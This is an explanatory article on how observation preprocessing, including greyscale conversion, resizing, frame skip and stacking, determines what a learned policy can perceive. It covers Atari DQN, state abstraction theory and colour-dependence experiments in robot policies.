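# How observation preprocessing changes what a learned policy can perceive

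## What reaches the policy: observations and preprocessing

A learned policy is a function, usually a neural network, that takes in information about its surroundings and returns an action. Its behavior comes from training rather than hand-written rules. In reinforcement learning, the network acts, a reward signal scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make higher-scoring actions more likely. In imitation learning, the algorithm adjusts the network to match a human operator's recorded actions. Game-playing programs, robot arms and industrial controllers can run on such policies.

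An observation, written o, is what a camera, a game screen or a set of gauges delivers at one moment. Before it reaches the network, a short piece of ordinary code shrinks images, drops colour, skips some moments and puts numbers on a common scale. This step is called preprocessing and is written φ (the Greek letter phi). *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) used this notation for the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned seven Atari games from the screen image. The policy π receives only the processed input φ(o), so its action is π(φ(o)). A programmer fixes φ before training begins, and training changes only π.

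### One Atari frame, step by step

The Atari 2600 is a games console of the 1970s that researchers run as an emulator. Its screen refreshes 60 times a second. The documentation page Gymnasium's *Atari*, from a widely used open-source library of training environments, gives the colour observation as a grid 210 pixels high and 160 wide, with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255 for each pixel. That makes 100,800 numbers. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, set out the standard pipeline in full:

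| Step | Shape afterwards | Numbers | Bytes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take two colour frames | 2 × 210 × 160 × 3 | 201,600 | 201,600 | |
| Combine them | 210 × 160 × 3 | 100,800 | 100,800 | Keep flickering objects |
| Convert to greyscale | 210 × 160 | 33,600 | 33,600 | Save computation and memory |
| Resize | 84 × 84 | 7,056 | 7,056 | Save computation and memory |
| Stack four results | 84 × 84 × 4 | 28,224 | 28,224 | Show motion |
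| Scale to 0–1 | 84 × 84 × 4 | 28,224 | 112,896 | Suit network training |

The two frames at the top come from a group of four. The policy chooses an action only on every fourth frame, and the emulator repeats that action in between, which is called frame skip. Running the emulator takes far less computation than running the network, so a skip of k lets the agent play roughly k times as many games in the same time, as Mnih and colleagues pointed out. The pipeline discards the first two frames of each group and merges the last two, keeping the larger value for every pixel and colour. An object that the console draws only on alternate frames therefore still appears in the merged frame.

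Greyscale conversion replaces a pixel's three colour values with one brightness value, Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B. A red pixel with the values 200, 72 and 72 becomes 110.

Resizing makes the largest reduction, from 33,600 numbers to 7,056. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues shrank the frame to 110 by 84, which keeps its proportions, and then cropped it to an 84 by 84 square that roughly covered the playing area. They needed the square only because their graphics processor (GPU) code for convolutions, the network's image-filtering layers, required square inputs. The version that Mhammedi and Cohan describe skips the crop and squeezes the whole frame into the square, so the height shrinks by a factor of 2.5 and the width by about 1.9.

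The policy receives a stack of frames because a single frame doesn't show movement. In Pong and Breakout, for example, one frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is going, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. A stack of four processed frames shows the direction. With a skip of four, the stack covers 16 emulator frames, as *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) notes, or a little over a quarter of a second, though only eight of those frames contribute any pixels.

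Scaling divides every value by 255, so the red pixel's 110 becomes about 0.43. This step loses no information, but storing the results as four-byte decimals takes more memory. DQN learns from a store of past experience, which in 2013 held the last million frames. At 84 by 84 pixels, a million frames take about 7 gigabytes with one byte per pixel and about 28 as four-byte decimals. In raw colour, they would take about 101. The Gymnasium code for this pipeline therefore leaves scaling off by default, with a warning that turning it on reduces the memory savings available when stacking frames.

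The whole pipeline reduces 16 colour frames, or about 1.6 million numbers, to 28,224 numbers, a factor of 57. But the count of numbers is a poor guide to how much the policy can find out. The console's entire working memory is 128 bytes, which *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) describes as the true underlying state of the game. The stacked input is about 220 times larger and can still lack a fact that the 128 bytes contain.

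Even the standard pipeline has variants. Mhammedi and Cohan merge the two frames in colour and then convert to grey, while the Gymnasium code converts each frame to grey and then merges. If a pixel is red (200, 0, 0) in one frame and blue (0, 0, 200) in the next, merging first gives a grey value of 83 with the weights above, and converting first gives 60. The order makes no difference for pixels that are the same in both frames, which is most of them.

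### How the sizes became a convention

Mnih and colleagues explained why they shrank the frame and made it square, but not why they chose 84 by 84 pixels. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) traces what later work did with that size. When Machado and colleagues set out good practice for Atari experiments in 2018, they covered randomness, the ending of episodes and evaluation, but accepted 84 by 84 as given. Experiments on DeepMind's simulated control tasks used the same size, but in colour and with a stack of three frames. Procgen, a suite of 16 procedurally generated games, used 64 by 64 in colour without a stack, and also gave no justification for the resolution. Trumpp and colleagues attribute these choices to convenience and the pressure for reproducibility, since a researcher who changes the image size can no longer compare scores cleanly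 with earlier work.

Software then spread the habit. Besides Gymnasium, Stable-Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers* and EnvPool, two other open-source tools, produce greyscale images of 84 by 84 unless the user asks for something else. Anyone who installs one of these libraries and keeps the defaults inherits a decision of 2013. (The Stable-Baselines3 wrapper also clips rewards to −1, 0 or 1 and ends a training episode when the player loses a life. Those settings affect what the policy learns from, and leave its input unchanged.)

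### The same step outside Atari

Many recent robot policies build on a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and answers in text, which may be a command or an action. *Beyond Which* (2026) describes a policy with one camera pointed at the scene and one on the robot's wrist. The pipeline resizes both views to 224 by 224 pixels for the vision-language model, 518 by 518 for a second network that estimates depth, and 512 by 512 for a third that recovers geometry, so each network receives the same observation with a different amount of detail.

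Here too, the image size was first chosen to save computation. *PaliGemma* (2024), which presents a vision-language model for reuse in other tasks, calls its starting resolution of 224 pixels "relatively low and economical". *OpenVLA* (2024), which presents a robot policy, compared 224 by 224 pixels with 384 by 384, found no difference in performance, and chose the smaller size because training with the larger one took three times as long. This is a better justification than anyone gave for 84 pixels, although the comparison covers only the tasks in the paper's evaluation.

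An agent that operates a computer may send screenshots to a vision-language model, which has its own input size. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) gives the input sizes of two open models. LLaVA-1.5 pads an image to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels, while InternVL3.5 accepts 448 by 448 and has an option to split a large image into several parts. If a 1920 by 1080 screenshot were preprocessed for LLaVA-1.5, letters 12 pixels high would shrink to about 2 pixels, and a button's label could become unreadable before the model processed the image.

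Numeric sensor readings come in different units and ranges, so preprocessing often rescales them. In *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), the robot reports the configuration of its two arms as a list of numbers, and the pipeline normalises each number using its 1st and 99th percentiles in the training data. Rescaling alone loses almost no information. Many pipelines also clip values, which loses information when readings fall outside the limits. If a pressure controller caps its input at 100, for example, readings of 120 and 150 both arrive as 100.

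### Collisions

The two pressure readings form a collision, which means that preprocessing turns two different situations into the same input, or into inputs that differ by less than the noise. If φ(o₁) = φ(o₂), then π(φ(o₁)) = π(φ(o₂)) for every possible π. A policy that chooses at random will choose with the same probabilities in both situations. More training cannot help, since it only replaces one π with another. If the inputs are not identical, how much a policy can use the difference depends on its size relative to the noise. For example, if a warning lamp changes one pixel by a single grey level and camera noise changes it by two or three, a policy can make little use of the lamp's signal.

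When φ combines several moments, as the Atari stack does, o₁ and o₂ stand for short sequences of observations, and the length of the sequence determines which situations collide. With one frame per input, a Pong ball moving towards the paddle gives the same input as a ball at the same spot moving away, but with four frames the inputs differ. Mnih and colleagues used an older term for this, writing that many game states are "perceptually aliased" if one looks only at the current screen.

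Stacking recent frames does not capture longer histories. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms, a player may pass through the same room several times with different things left to do, and the last quarter of a second can look alike on each visit. For context, Mhammedi and Cohan added a fifth frame to the stack for this game, the one in which the player last earned a reward. A network with an internal memory of earlier inputs, which the standard four-frame DQN lacks, could in principle distinguish such visits without the extra frame.

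### Three failures that look alike from outside

Suppose a robot arm should stop when a small lamp on a machine turns red, but it keeps moving. At least three different faults could cause this, and they would all look the same to an observer.

The fact may be absent from the processed input. Perhaps greyscale gave the red and green lamps the same brightness, or resizing blended the lamp into its casing. In the Atari game Venture, the player appears as a small bright dot that ordinary resizing would smooth away, so Mhammedi and Cohan added a step that keeps the brightest pixel of each 2 by 2 block before shrinking the image. A fact is absent only if the policy can't infer it from anything else in the input. If a visible barrier always drops when the lamp turns red, the policy can still work out the lamp's colour.

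The input may also contain the fact without the network having learned to represent it, so the network's internal activity does not vary usefully with the lamp. Training may have included too few red lamps, or the network may be poorly suited to the input. In a fairly clean comparison, *VLM4VLA* (2026) trained robot policies on the same 224 by 224 images, once adjusting the part of the network that encodes images and once freezing it. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark that counts how many tasks a robot completes in a row, the smaller model averaged 3.86 tasks with the adjusted encoder and 2.86 with the frozen one. Preprocessing cannot explain the difference, because the pixels were identical, and raising the resolution to 768 by 768 closed none of the gap. However, the lower average does not show which facts the frozen encoder failed to pass on.

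Information can also be both absent and poorly represented. *PaliGemma* shrank images to 224 pixels and enlarged them again to 448, which gave the model the information of the small image but the processing capacity of the large one. On tasks where resolution mattered, roughly half of the benefit of 448 pixels over 224 came from the extra information and half from the extra capacity.

Finally, the network may represent a fact without that fact affecting its action. Such and colleagues found a neuron in a network trained on the game Seaquest that responds strongly to image patches containing a submarine. The response shows that the network represents the submarine, but doesn't by itself show that the submarine affects which move the network picks. Similarly, the robot's network may have learned to stop only for an operator's raised hand, because a hand was raised every time the lamp was red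 in training. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) argues that something similar happens in robot policies that take spoken or written commands. According to its subtitle, shortcuts based on the instruction override what the images show. Its experiments include objects at their training positions and at six new ones. At the new positions, a policy that has tied an object's name to a place would reach for the wrong spot.

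Each of these problems needs a different remedy. If the lamp is absent from the input, only changing φ or adding a sensor can restore it. If the lamp is in the input but the network does not represent it, more varied data, a different architecture or an unfrozen encoder may be enough. If the network represents the lamp but the lamp does not affect the policy's actions, the training data need cases in which the lamp turns red and nobody raises a hand.

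## Deciding which distinctions the task needs

The Atari pipeline discards so much detail that many different screens must end up as the same input. Often this does no harm. *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of someone deciding how to walk from the bedroom to the kitchen, who doesn't need to think about where the car is. Two situations that differ only in the car's location call for the same steps, so a policy doesn't need to tell them apart.

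*Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* (Chrisman, 1992) describes a harmful case of perceptual aliasing. A robot can see only forwards, and whether it should back up depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it. The view ahead is the same either way, but the best action is different.

A distinction the task needs may occupy only a few pixels. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that must surface for air. Surfacing with a rescued diver refills the air, but the player loses a life by surfacing without one. Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) point out in *Graying the black box* that only a few pixels show whether a diver is on board. Those pixels survived preprocessing in the DQN they examined. The network's internal activity differed depending on whether the submarine carried a diver, and the policy had learned not to surface without one. Preprocessing that blurred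 those pixels away would leave the picture looking almost the same.

### What a collision costs

For a single decision, the average loss from acting on the processed input is:

loss = E[max_a Q(s,a)] − E[max_a E(Q(s,a) | φ(o))]

Here s is the true situation behind the observation o, and a is an action. Q(s,a) is the average reward for taking action a in situation s. E is an average over situations, weighted by how often each one occurs, and max_a is the highest value over all actions. The inner average, E(Q(s,a) | φ(o)), covers only the situations that share the processed input φ(o).

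In the first term, the decision-maker knows the situation and picks the best action for it. In the second, the decision-maker knows only φ(o) and has to pick one action for every situation that shares it. The loss is never negative, and it is zero if, for every processed input, a single action is best in all the situations that produce it.

This loss includes anything the sensor itself missed. We can isolate the effect of preprocessing by replacing the Q(s,a) before the minus sign with E(Q(s,a) | o), its average given the unprocessed observation.

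Suppose a robot has to pass a machine with a signal lamp. The reward is 1 for going on green, −10 for going on red, and 0 for stopping. Converting the image to greyscale has given red and green the same brightness, and nothing else in the input reveals the colour.

| Share of green | Mean with colour | Mean for "always go" | Best policy without colour | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.89 | Always go | 0.10 |
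| 95% | 0.95 | 0.45 | Always go | 0.50 |
| 91% | 0.91 | 0.01 | Always go | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −4.50 | Always stop | 0.50 |

Suppose going earns 1 on green and −10 on red, stopping earns 0, and preprocessing has removed the light's color. If the light is green 95% of the time, always going earns an average of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, which beats stopping. This policy makes the right choice 19 times out of 20, but it runs every red light. If the light is green 50% of the time, the best policy never moves. Both policies earn 0.50 less than one that can see the color, but people would notice on the first day that a robot never moves, and might not notice that it runs red lights until an accident. The best policy switches from going to stopping when the share of green falls below 10/11, or about 91%, and the loss from not seeing the color is largest at that point.

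### Why discarding information can't raise the best possible score

In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) called source A more informative than source B if anyone with A can match any result that B allows, for every possible decision and however mistakes are penalized. He credited this definition to Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives the equivalent condition that someone could produce B from A by adding randomness, which economists call garbling. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) extended the result to sources with infinitely many possible outcomes.

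Preprocessing is a deterministic garbling of the observation. A policy that receives the observation o can compute φ(o) and act exactly as a policy that receives only φ(o) would, so the best attainable score with o is at least as high. Adding noise can't raise the best attainable score either. If the robot's colour signal is wrong one time in ten and 95% of lights are green, the best policy still follows the signal, but its average score drops from 0.95 to 0.805 because the robot runs a tenth of the red lights and stops at a tenth of the green ones.

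Many pipelines have no general ranking because the condition is exact. For example, neither a small colour image nor a large grey one can be computed from the other, so some tasks favour the colour image and others the grey one. A builder needs to know which facts the task depends on to choose between them.

Blackwell's theorem is about the best possible use of the information, which training with limited data and a particular algorithm may not find.

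### When decisions follow one another

In a sequence of decisions, Q(s,a) has to include later rewards. The policy's choices also affect which situations it meets. A robot that runs a red light may end up jammed against the machine, a position that a robot with colour vision would hardly ever reach. The average therefore has to be taken over the situations that the limited policy reaches, and the losses from successive decisions add up.

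Learning can also go wrong when the collision looks harmless. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, introduced the term perceptual aliasing and illustrated the problem with a row of seven positions, numbered 0 to 6, and a goal at the right-hand end worth 5,000. Each step away from the goal multiplies a position's value by 0.8. Positions 2 and 5 look identical to the learner, but the best action is always to move right, so the collision should do no harm.

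Whitehead and Ballard examined Q-learning, which estimates the future reward for each action and is the basis of DQN. The true value of position 2 is 2,048 and that of position 5 is 4,000, but the learner keeps one estimate for both. From position 4, the next step towards the goal is position 5, so the learner values position 4 at 0.8 times the shared estimate. From position 3, a step left leads to position 2, which has the full shared estimate, and a step right leads to position 4, which has only 0.8 of it. The learner therefore rates the step left higher, although it leads away from the goal. Even a learner that starts with the best policy drifts away from it and then switches between policies without settling.

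A policy that always moves right exists and needs no distinction between positions 2 and 5. The trouble comes from learning through values.

### The theory of state abstraction

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought many such results together. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a sequence of decisions, in which the current state and action determine the chances of what comes next. A state abstraction is a rule for treating several states as one, which makes it a φ under another name. The same three researchers restated the main results as Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. They distinguished five rules, from the strictest to the loosest:

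| Symbol | States may merge if they share | Planning on the merged states | Q-learning on the merged states |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ_model | The rewards and next states of every action | Finds a best policy | Finds a best policy |
| φ_Qπ | The value of every action under every policy | Finds a best policy | Finds a best policy |
| φ_Q* | The value of every action under best play | Finds a best policy | Finds a best policy |
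| φ_a* | The best action and its value | Finds a best policy | Finds a best policy, though its estimates may never settle |
| φ_π* | The best action only | Can find a worse policy | Can settle on a worse policy |

The row of seven positions belongs in the bottom line of the table. Positions 2 and 5 have the same best action, but its value differs between them.

Walsh and colleagues compared three of the rules on a small grid whose states have four variables: horizontal position, vertical position, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour and incurs a penalty that depends on the current colour. This action is never worth taking, but φ_Q* keeps the colour because it affects how bad the action is. φ_a* drops the colour and keeps both coordinates. φ_π* keeps only the horizontal position, and planning with that alone gives a worse policy. They add that methods that search directly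 over policies, without estimating values, may still work with φ_π*.

The choice of algorithm therefore affects what preprocessing can safely discard. A builder who trains a policy with DQN or another value-based method should also keep facts that strongly affect future reward, even if they never change the best action. The theorems assume exact matches and don't cover a large network that receives four frames at once, so the last row of the table describes a possible problem for such a network, not a predicted one.

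McCallum (1993) turned the idea into a learning method in *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory*. His agent begins with few internal states and splits one only when the split helps it predict future reward. It ends up with as much memory as the task requires, which may be far less than a full model of its surroundings would need. Walsh and colleagues class this "utile distinction" as a form of φ_a*.

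### What can rescue a lost fact

Memory helps if an earlier input contained the missing information. A robot that drove past the battery charger can remember that the charger is now behind it. But memory can't restore a colour that greyscale conversion removes from every frame.

A fixed window of recent inputs, such as the Atari frame stack, can be too short, as in Montezuma's Revenge. McCallum's follow-up, *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning*, explains why a longer window isn't always better. The number of input combinations to learn grows exponentially with the window's length. With ten possible inputs, a window of two has 100 combinations and a window of four has 10,000. Most tasks also need different amounts of memory at different moments.

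Looking again can also help an agent tell situations apart. Whitehead and Ballard let their agent redirect its attention four times before each physical action, and their algorithm learned to rely less on views whose predicted reward was higher than the reward that followed. This required a deterministic world and at least one adequate view of each situation. Adding a second sensor is often simpler. If the machine's controller reports the lamp's state over a cable, the camera image can stay grey.

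When preprocessing removes a distinction the task needs, a correlated cue that nobody planned often makes up for it. Suppose the machine has separate red and green lamps, with the red one on top. In a grey image, the policy can still tell which lamp is lit from its position, and it scores the full 0.95. Then the robot moves to a site where the green lamp is on top. The policy now goes on red and stops on green, for an average of −0.5. Ignoring the lamps and always going would still earn 0.45.

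A policy can also rely on a misleading cue when the observation clearly shows the information it needs. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, tested agents on Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. An agent given the standard grey frames scored 21. They then changed the opponent so that it stood still while the ball moved away from it. This should not make the game harder, but the agent's score fell to about −4. In normal play, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and the agent had apparently learned to use that paddle's position to place its own.

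### The case for removing information

If extra information can mislead a policy, removing some of it might help. This doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, which is about the best possible policy, because training may find a much worse one.

One reason to leave out irrelevant distinctions is that they increase the amount of data a learner needs. If the learner treats every state separately, each irrelevant yes-or-no fact in its input doubles the number of cases it has to learn, so ten such facts multiply that number by 1,024. Neural networks reduce this problem by generalising across similar inputs, but they do not remove it. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes how the best abstraction depends on the size of the dataset. A fine abstraction that stays faithful to the task is better when the dataset is large, but a coarse one that loses real information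 may be preferable when it is small, because the learner has fewer quantities to estimate and can estimate them more accurately.

Another reason to discard a distinction is that it can give the policy a misleading cue. Researchers in imitation learning call one version of this problem causal confusion. Suppose an operator stops a robot arm by pressing a button, and a console light visible to the camera comes on with each press. A network trained on the recordings can match the operator almost perfectly with the rule "stop when the console light is on". But once the policy controls the arm, nobody presses the button, so the light stays off and the arm never stops. Cropping the console out of the image would force the network to learn from what the operator was reacting to, as long as that is also in the input.

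Blüml and colleagues tested the effect of removing information from the input with OCCAM, a method that finds the objects on an Atari screen and blanks out everything else. An object mask keeps each object's appearance, while a binary mask replaces each object with a plain white box. They trained agents on 12 games with the same algorithm but different inputs, for 40 million frames each, then tested them on the original games and on modified versions without further training. Each score is the average of the middle half of the results from 30 episodes, ten from each of three training runs.

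| Game | Ordinary grey frames | Object masks | Binary masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Pong, opponent pauses | −4 | 20 | 11 |
| Boxing | 96 | 97 | 99 |
| Boxing, players recoloured | −2 | 77 | 96 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,174 | 5,880 | 4,833 |
| Riverraid | 7,849 | 7,939 | 8,077 |
| Riverraid, objects recoloured | 393 | 7,674 | 8,179 |
| Riverraid, straight river | 6,689 | 2,904 | 2,705 |

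On the original games, masking usually lowered scores little, if at all, and sometimes raised them considerably, as in Ms. Pac-Man, where the masks hide the maze. In Amidar, a similar maze game, all the masked agents scored somewhat lower than the ordinary one. The recolouring results are striking, but for binary masks they follow almost directly from the design, since a white box looks the same whatever the object's colour.

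The Pong result is harder to interpret because the misleading cue, the opponent's paddle, was still in the masked input. Blüml and colleagues suggest that masking, together with the network's tendency to link nearby things, made the ball the easier cue to learn. Removing more information from the input did not bring further improvement. An agent that received only a list of object properties, such as position and size, also scored 21 in normal play but lost 21–0 to the pausing opponent. The runs also varied widely, and the interval around the binary-mask score of 11 runs from −2 to 20.

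In Riverraid, the player flies a jet along a river, and the masks hide the river. The masked agents still did well on the original course, which can be learned by repetition. When the course changed to a straight river, they kept only about a third of their score, while the agent with ordinary frames kept 85%. The task required agents to see the river's shape, but scores on the original course didn't reveal this. Keeping information in the observation isn't always enough, either. On later Ms. Pac-Man levels with unfamiliar mazes, the agents with ordinary frames could see the walls, but their score still fell from 3,174 to between 101 and 561.

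The object positions in these experiments came from OCAtari, a toolkit built for Atari games. A robot would need a detector for real scenes, and any object the detector missed would be missing from the policy's input.

A coarse description can also speed up learning without replacing the full input. In *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to cross a grid of eight rooms. They first solved a simplified map of only the rooms and their connections, then used the solution to give the agent extra reward for reaching more promising rooms. The agent still received its exact position. If a builder wants simplification mainly for faster learning, adding reward this way is safer than deleting information, because an error in the simplified map misguides training but doesn't make different situations look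 the same to the agent.

### Demonstrators who see more than the learner

In imitation learning, the demonstrator often has better information than the policy. An operator standing beside the robot sees the lamp in colour, hears the machine and remembers what happened a minute ago, while the policy may receive only a small grey image. The training data then contain identical inputs with different actions, and the differences look like random variation in the operator's behaviour.

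If the lamp is green 95% of the time, a network that learns the operator's action frequencies will go 95% of the time, whatever the colour. A network that always takes the most common action will always go, so it will match the operator in 95% of cases but run every red light. If the action is a speed and the network minimises squared error, it will learn the average speed and pass every lamp at 95% of the operator's normal speed.

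An imitator can do much worse than the loss formula predicts. At 50% green, a reinforcement learner that can't see colour would stop every time and earn 0, because it experiences the penalties. An imitator that copies the operator's frequencies would go half the time and average −2.25, because the recordings contain the operator's actions but not the penalties for mistakes.

More demonstrations of the same kind don't help, and a more careful operator may make things worse by responding to even subtler cues. The builder can either give the policy the missing information or hide it from the operator too. If the operator controls the robot while watching only the processed images, the demonstrations can't depend on anything that φ removed. If the operator can't do the task this way, the images probably lack information the task needs, although people also struggle to read some inputs that a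 network can use.

### Listing the needed distinctions

Before choosing any preprocessing, a builder should write down the facts that change the best action. Operators can help by going through the actions one at a time and explaining what would make them choose a different one. Accident reports, the reward rules and the moments in recordings when an operator suddenly changed course will suggest more. For the robot arm beside the machine, with invented numbers, the list might begin like this:

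| Fact | Best action | Smallest size | Lowest contrast | Shortest duration | Cost of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp is red | Stop | 8 × 8 pixels | Colour only, same brightness as green | 3 seconds | 10 |
| Hand near the gripper | Stop | 40 × 25 pixels | 15 grey levels between glove and bench | 0.3 seconds | 1,000 |
| Part is upside down | Turn it over | Notch 5 pixels wide | 30 grey levels | Until the arm lifts it | 2 |
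| Pressure is above 130 | Open the valve | A single reading | 130 against a normal 120 | 1 second | 50 |

Measurements of contrast, size and duration should come from the unprocessed observation in the worst conditions the policy will meet, such as a lamp at the far edge of the camera's view at dusk. Contrast matters most for greyscale conversion, size for resizing, and duration for frame skip. For a number such as pressure, the pipeline's clipping limits must lie beyond the point where the best action changes.

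The loss from a single miss should stay separate from how often the fact occurs. Multiplying them gives the average loss under only one set of conditions. In the lamp table, the average loss without colour is 0.10 per decision at a site with 99% green and 0.90 at one with 91%. A rare fact should stay on the list if missing it would cause a very large loss, like the hand near the gripper, even if it never appears in the training recordings.

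It also helps to note what else in the input could reveal each fact, and whether that link will hold everywhere the robot will work. If the lamp's colour can be inferred only from its position, the builder needs to know how the lamps are arranged on every machine at every site. Each row also provides a pair of situations, one with the fact and one without, for a collision search before training.

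## Choosing whether to keep colour

In the robot arm's list, the red lamp differs from the green one only in colour, so the builder has to decide whether the policy will receive colour at all. The usual greyscale formula is the one from the Atari pipeline:

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

The weights used to convert colour to greyscale come from television engineering and approximate how bright each colour looks to people. A change in green affects the grey value, Y, about twice as much as an equal change in red and five times as much as an equal change in blue. Going from black to the strongest blue raises Y by only 29 levels out of 255.

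Converting an image to greyscale replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values with a single grey value, Y. A pixel can have about 16.8 million colours but only 256 levels of grey, so each level stands for 65,536 colours on average. Storing Y with more decimals wouldn't fully restore the distinctions between colours, because Y stays exactly the same whenever the changes in red, green and blue satisfy 0.299ΔR + 0.587ΔG + 0.114ΔB = 0. Adding 100 to red and subtracting 51 from green comes close to this, changing Y by less than 0.04.

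Suppose the red lamp has the values (255, 0, 0) and the green lamp (0, 130, 0). The greyscale value Y is 76.2 for red and 76.3 for green, and both become 76. The conversion is working correctly, but a policy that relies on the lamp's brightness can't distinguish the stop signal from the go signal.

A typing error in the greyscale weights can also erase differences between colours. A green object (0, 180, 64) on a blue background (0, 0, 160) normally converts to grey values of 113 and 18, which are easy to tell apart. If someone types the green weight as 0.0587 instead of 0.587, both become 18 and the object vanishes. The program still runs, and the rest of the picture just looks darker. Converting a white pixel is a quick check, because the correct weights add up to 1 and give 255, while the mistyped ones give 120.

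*Deep Reinforcement Learning for 2D Physics-Based Object Manipulation in Clutter* (Renna, 2023) misprints the green weight for greyscale conversion as 0.0587 instead of 0.587. The weight matters in this thesis because a simulated gripper pushes a green object among blue clutter. The code may not have used the misprinted value.

### The missing fish in Seaquest

OpenAI (2017) described a case of this when it released its implementation of DQN. Its researchers noticed that the agent played Seaquest poorly, and when they looked at the processed frames, they found no fish. Fish are both targets and hazards in Seaquest, so the agent was losing lives to objects missing from its input.

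The researchers had miscalibrated the coefficients for green in the greyscale conversion, which made the fish disappear. They restored the fish by adjusting the colour values. OpenAI's Gym library, the predecessor of Gymnasium, then gained a function that lets a person play a game from the same observations as the agent.

The post doesn't give the coefficients or the scores before and after the fix, so we don't know how much the missing fish lowered the agent's score, or whether the cause was a typing error like the one above. Such bugs last because, as here, nothing crashes, and a poor score in reinforcement learning has many possible causes. OpenAI also looked at ten popular reimplementations of reinforcement learning algorithms. Six had subtle bugs that a community member had found and the programmers had confirmed.

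### Colour against greyscale in experiments

Researchers can test whether colour helps with a task by training one policy on colour images and another on grey ones, then comparing their performance. Feeding grey images to a policy trained on colour shows only whether that policy relies on colour.

The results of a robotics experiment show how far apart need and reliance can be. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, trained SmolVLA, a small robot policy built on a vision-language model, on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. They trained one version on ordinary images and another on images whose colours they had changed at random. They then tested both versions in colour and in grey:

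| Task suite | Ordinary training, colour test | Ordinary training, grey test | Random colours, colour test | Random colours, grey test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 81.2% | 0.0% | 79.4% | 80.1% |
| LIBERO-Object | 89.4% | 10.0% | 89.8% | 90.5% |
| LIBERO-10 | 58.4% | 0.0% | 50.2% | 47.8% |

The other version did about as well in grey as in colour, so the grey images contained enough information for most of the tasks. The ordinary version failed in grey because it had been trained without grey images and had learned to depend on colour. So a builder shouldn't add greyscale conversion to a policy that someone else trained on colour, even if the task doesn't need colour.

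Image classifiers depend on colour more for some classes than for others. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) tested GoogLeNet, a network trained in colour, on greyscale photographs. Accuracy fell for classes whose training photographs mostly shared a colour, even when the objects had distinctive shapes. Classes with more varied colours in training were less affected. Colour distinguishes a few classes, such as green snakes, from similar ones.

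*Flow-based Intrinsic Curiosity Module* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2019) directly compared colour and grey frames in Super Mario Bros., using reinforcement learning methods that give an agent extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The paper's own method, which measures unfamiliarity by how badly a network predicts the motion between two frames, did better with colour. A second method gained slightly from colour, and two others performed nearly the same either way.

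Yang and colleagues suggest that colour makes it easier to separate moving objects from still ones. The two methods that gained nothing rely mainly on random features, which may encode colour poorly. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one game and three runs per curve, and it appears to concern the curiosity module's input rather than the policy's. Still, it is a reminder that adding colour helps only if the network can use it.

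Some tasks need more than shape. In *GaussGym* (2025), a robot had to cross an obstacle field with a yellow patch on the floor that incurred a penalty. The policy with a colour camera avoided the patch. The policy with only a depth sensor walked through it, since a flat patch is the same distance away as the floor around it. The experiment didn't test greyscale, but a grey image would show the patch if the patch and floor differed enough in brightness.

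A network can sometimes infer colour from a grey image, but only by guessing from what the object is. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) used probes on pictures of objects in unusual colours. After greyscale conversion, a probe for the object's actual colour did little better than always guessing the most common colour, while probes for its typical colour still worked. A network might therefore infer yellow for a banana that is actually green. Object identity doesn't reveal the colour of a signal lamp, because the lamp has the same shape whichever colour it shows.

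### How a network learns to ignore colour

A policy can be insensitive to colour even when preprocessing keeps it. The cause is often data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images but leaves the correct action unchanged. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes several kinds, including greyscale augmentation, which removes colour from training images, and colour jitter, which randomly changes properties such as brightness, contrast and saturation, and often hue. Both are meant to stop the policy from depending on colours that change with lighting or weather.

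Shifting hue can do the most damage. Hue is an angle on the colour circle, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. Suppose a recording shows a robot following the instruction to pick up the red ball, with a blue ball beside it. A 120° shift makes the red ball green and the blue ball red, but the instruction and the recorded action stay the same. The recording now shows the robot reaching for a green ball when told to pick up the red one.

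If the hue shifts cover the whole colour circle evenly, a ball's hue in the altered image gives no information about its original hue. The network could in principle compare the two balls, because both hues shift by the same angle, but that is much harder to learn than recognising each ball by its own hue. The network will therefore probably learn to ignore colour.

If random greyscale affects only some of the images, colour is still reliable in the others, so the network can learn to use colour when it is there. But on the grey images it has the same problem as the imitator that can't see the lamp, and learns a compromise between the operator's actions.

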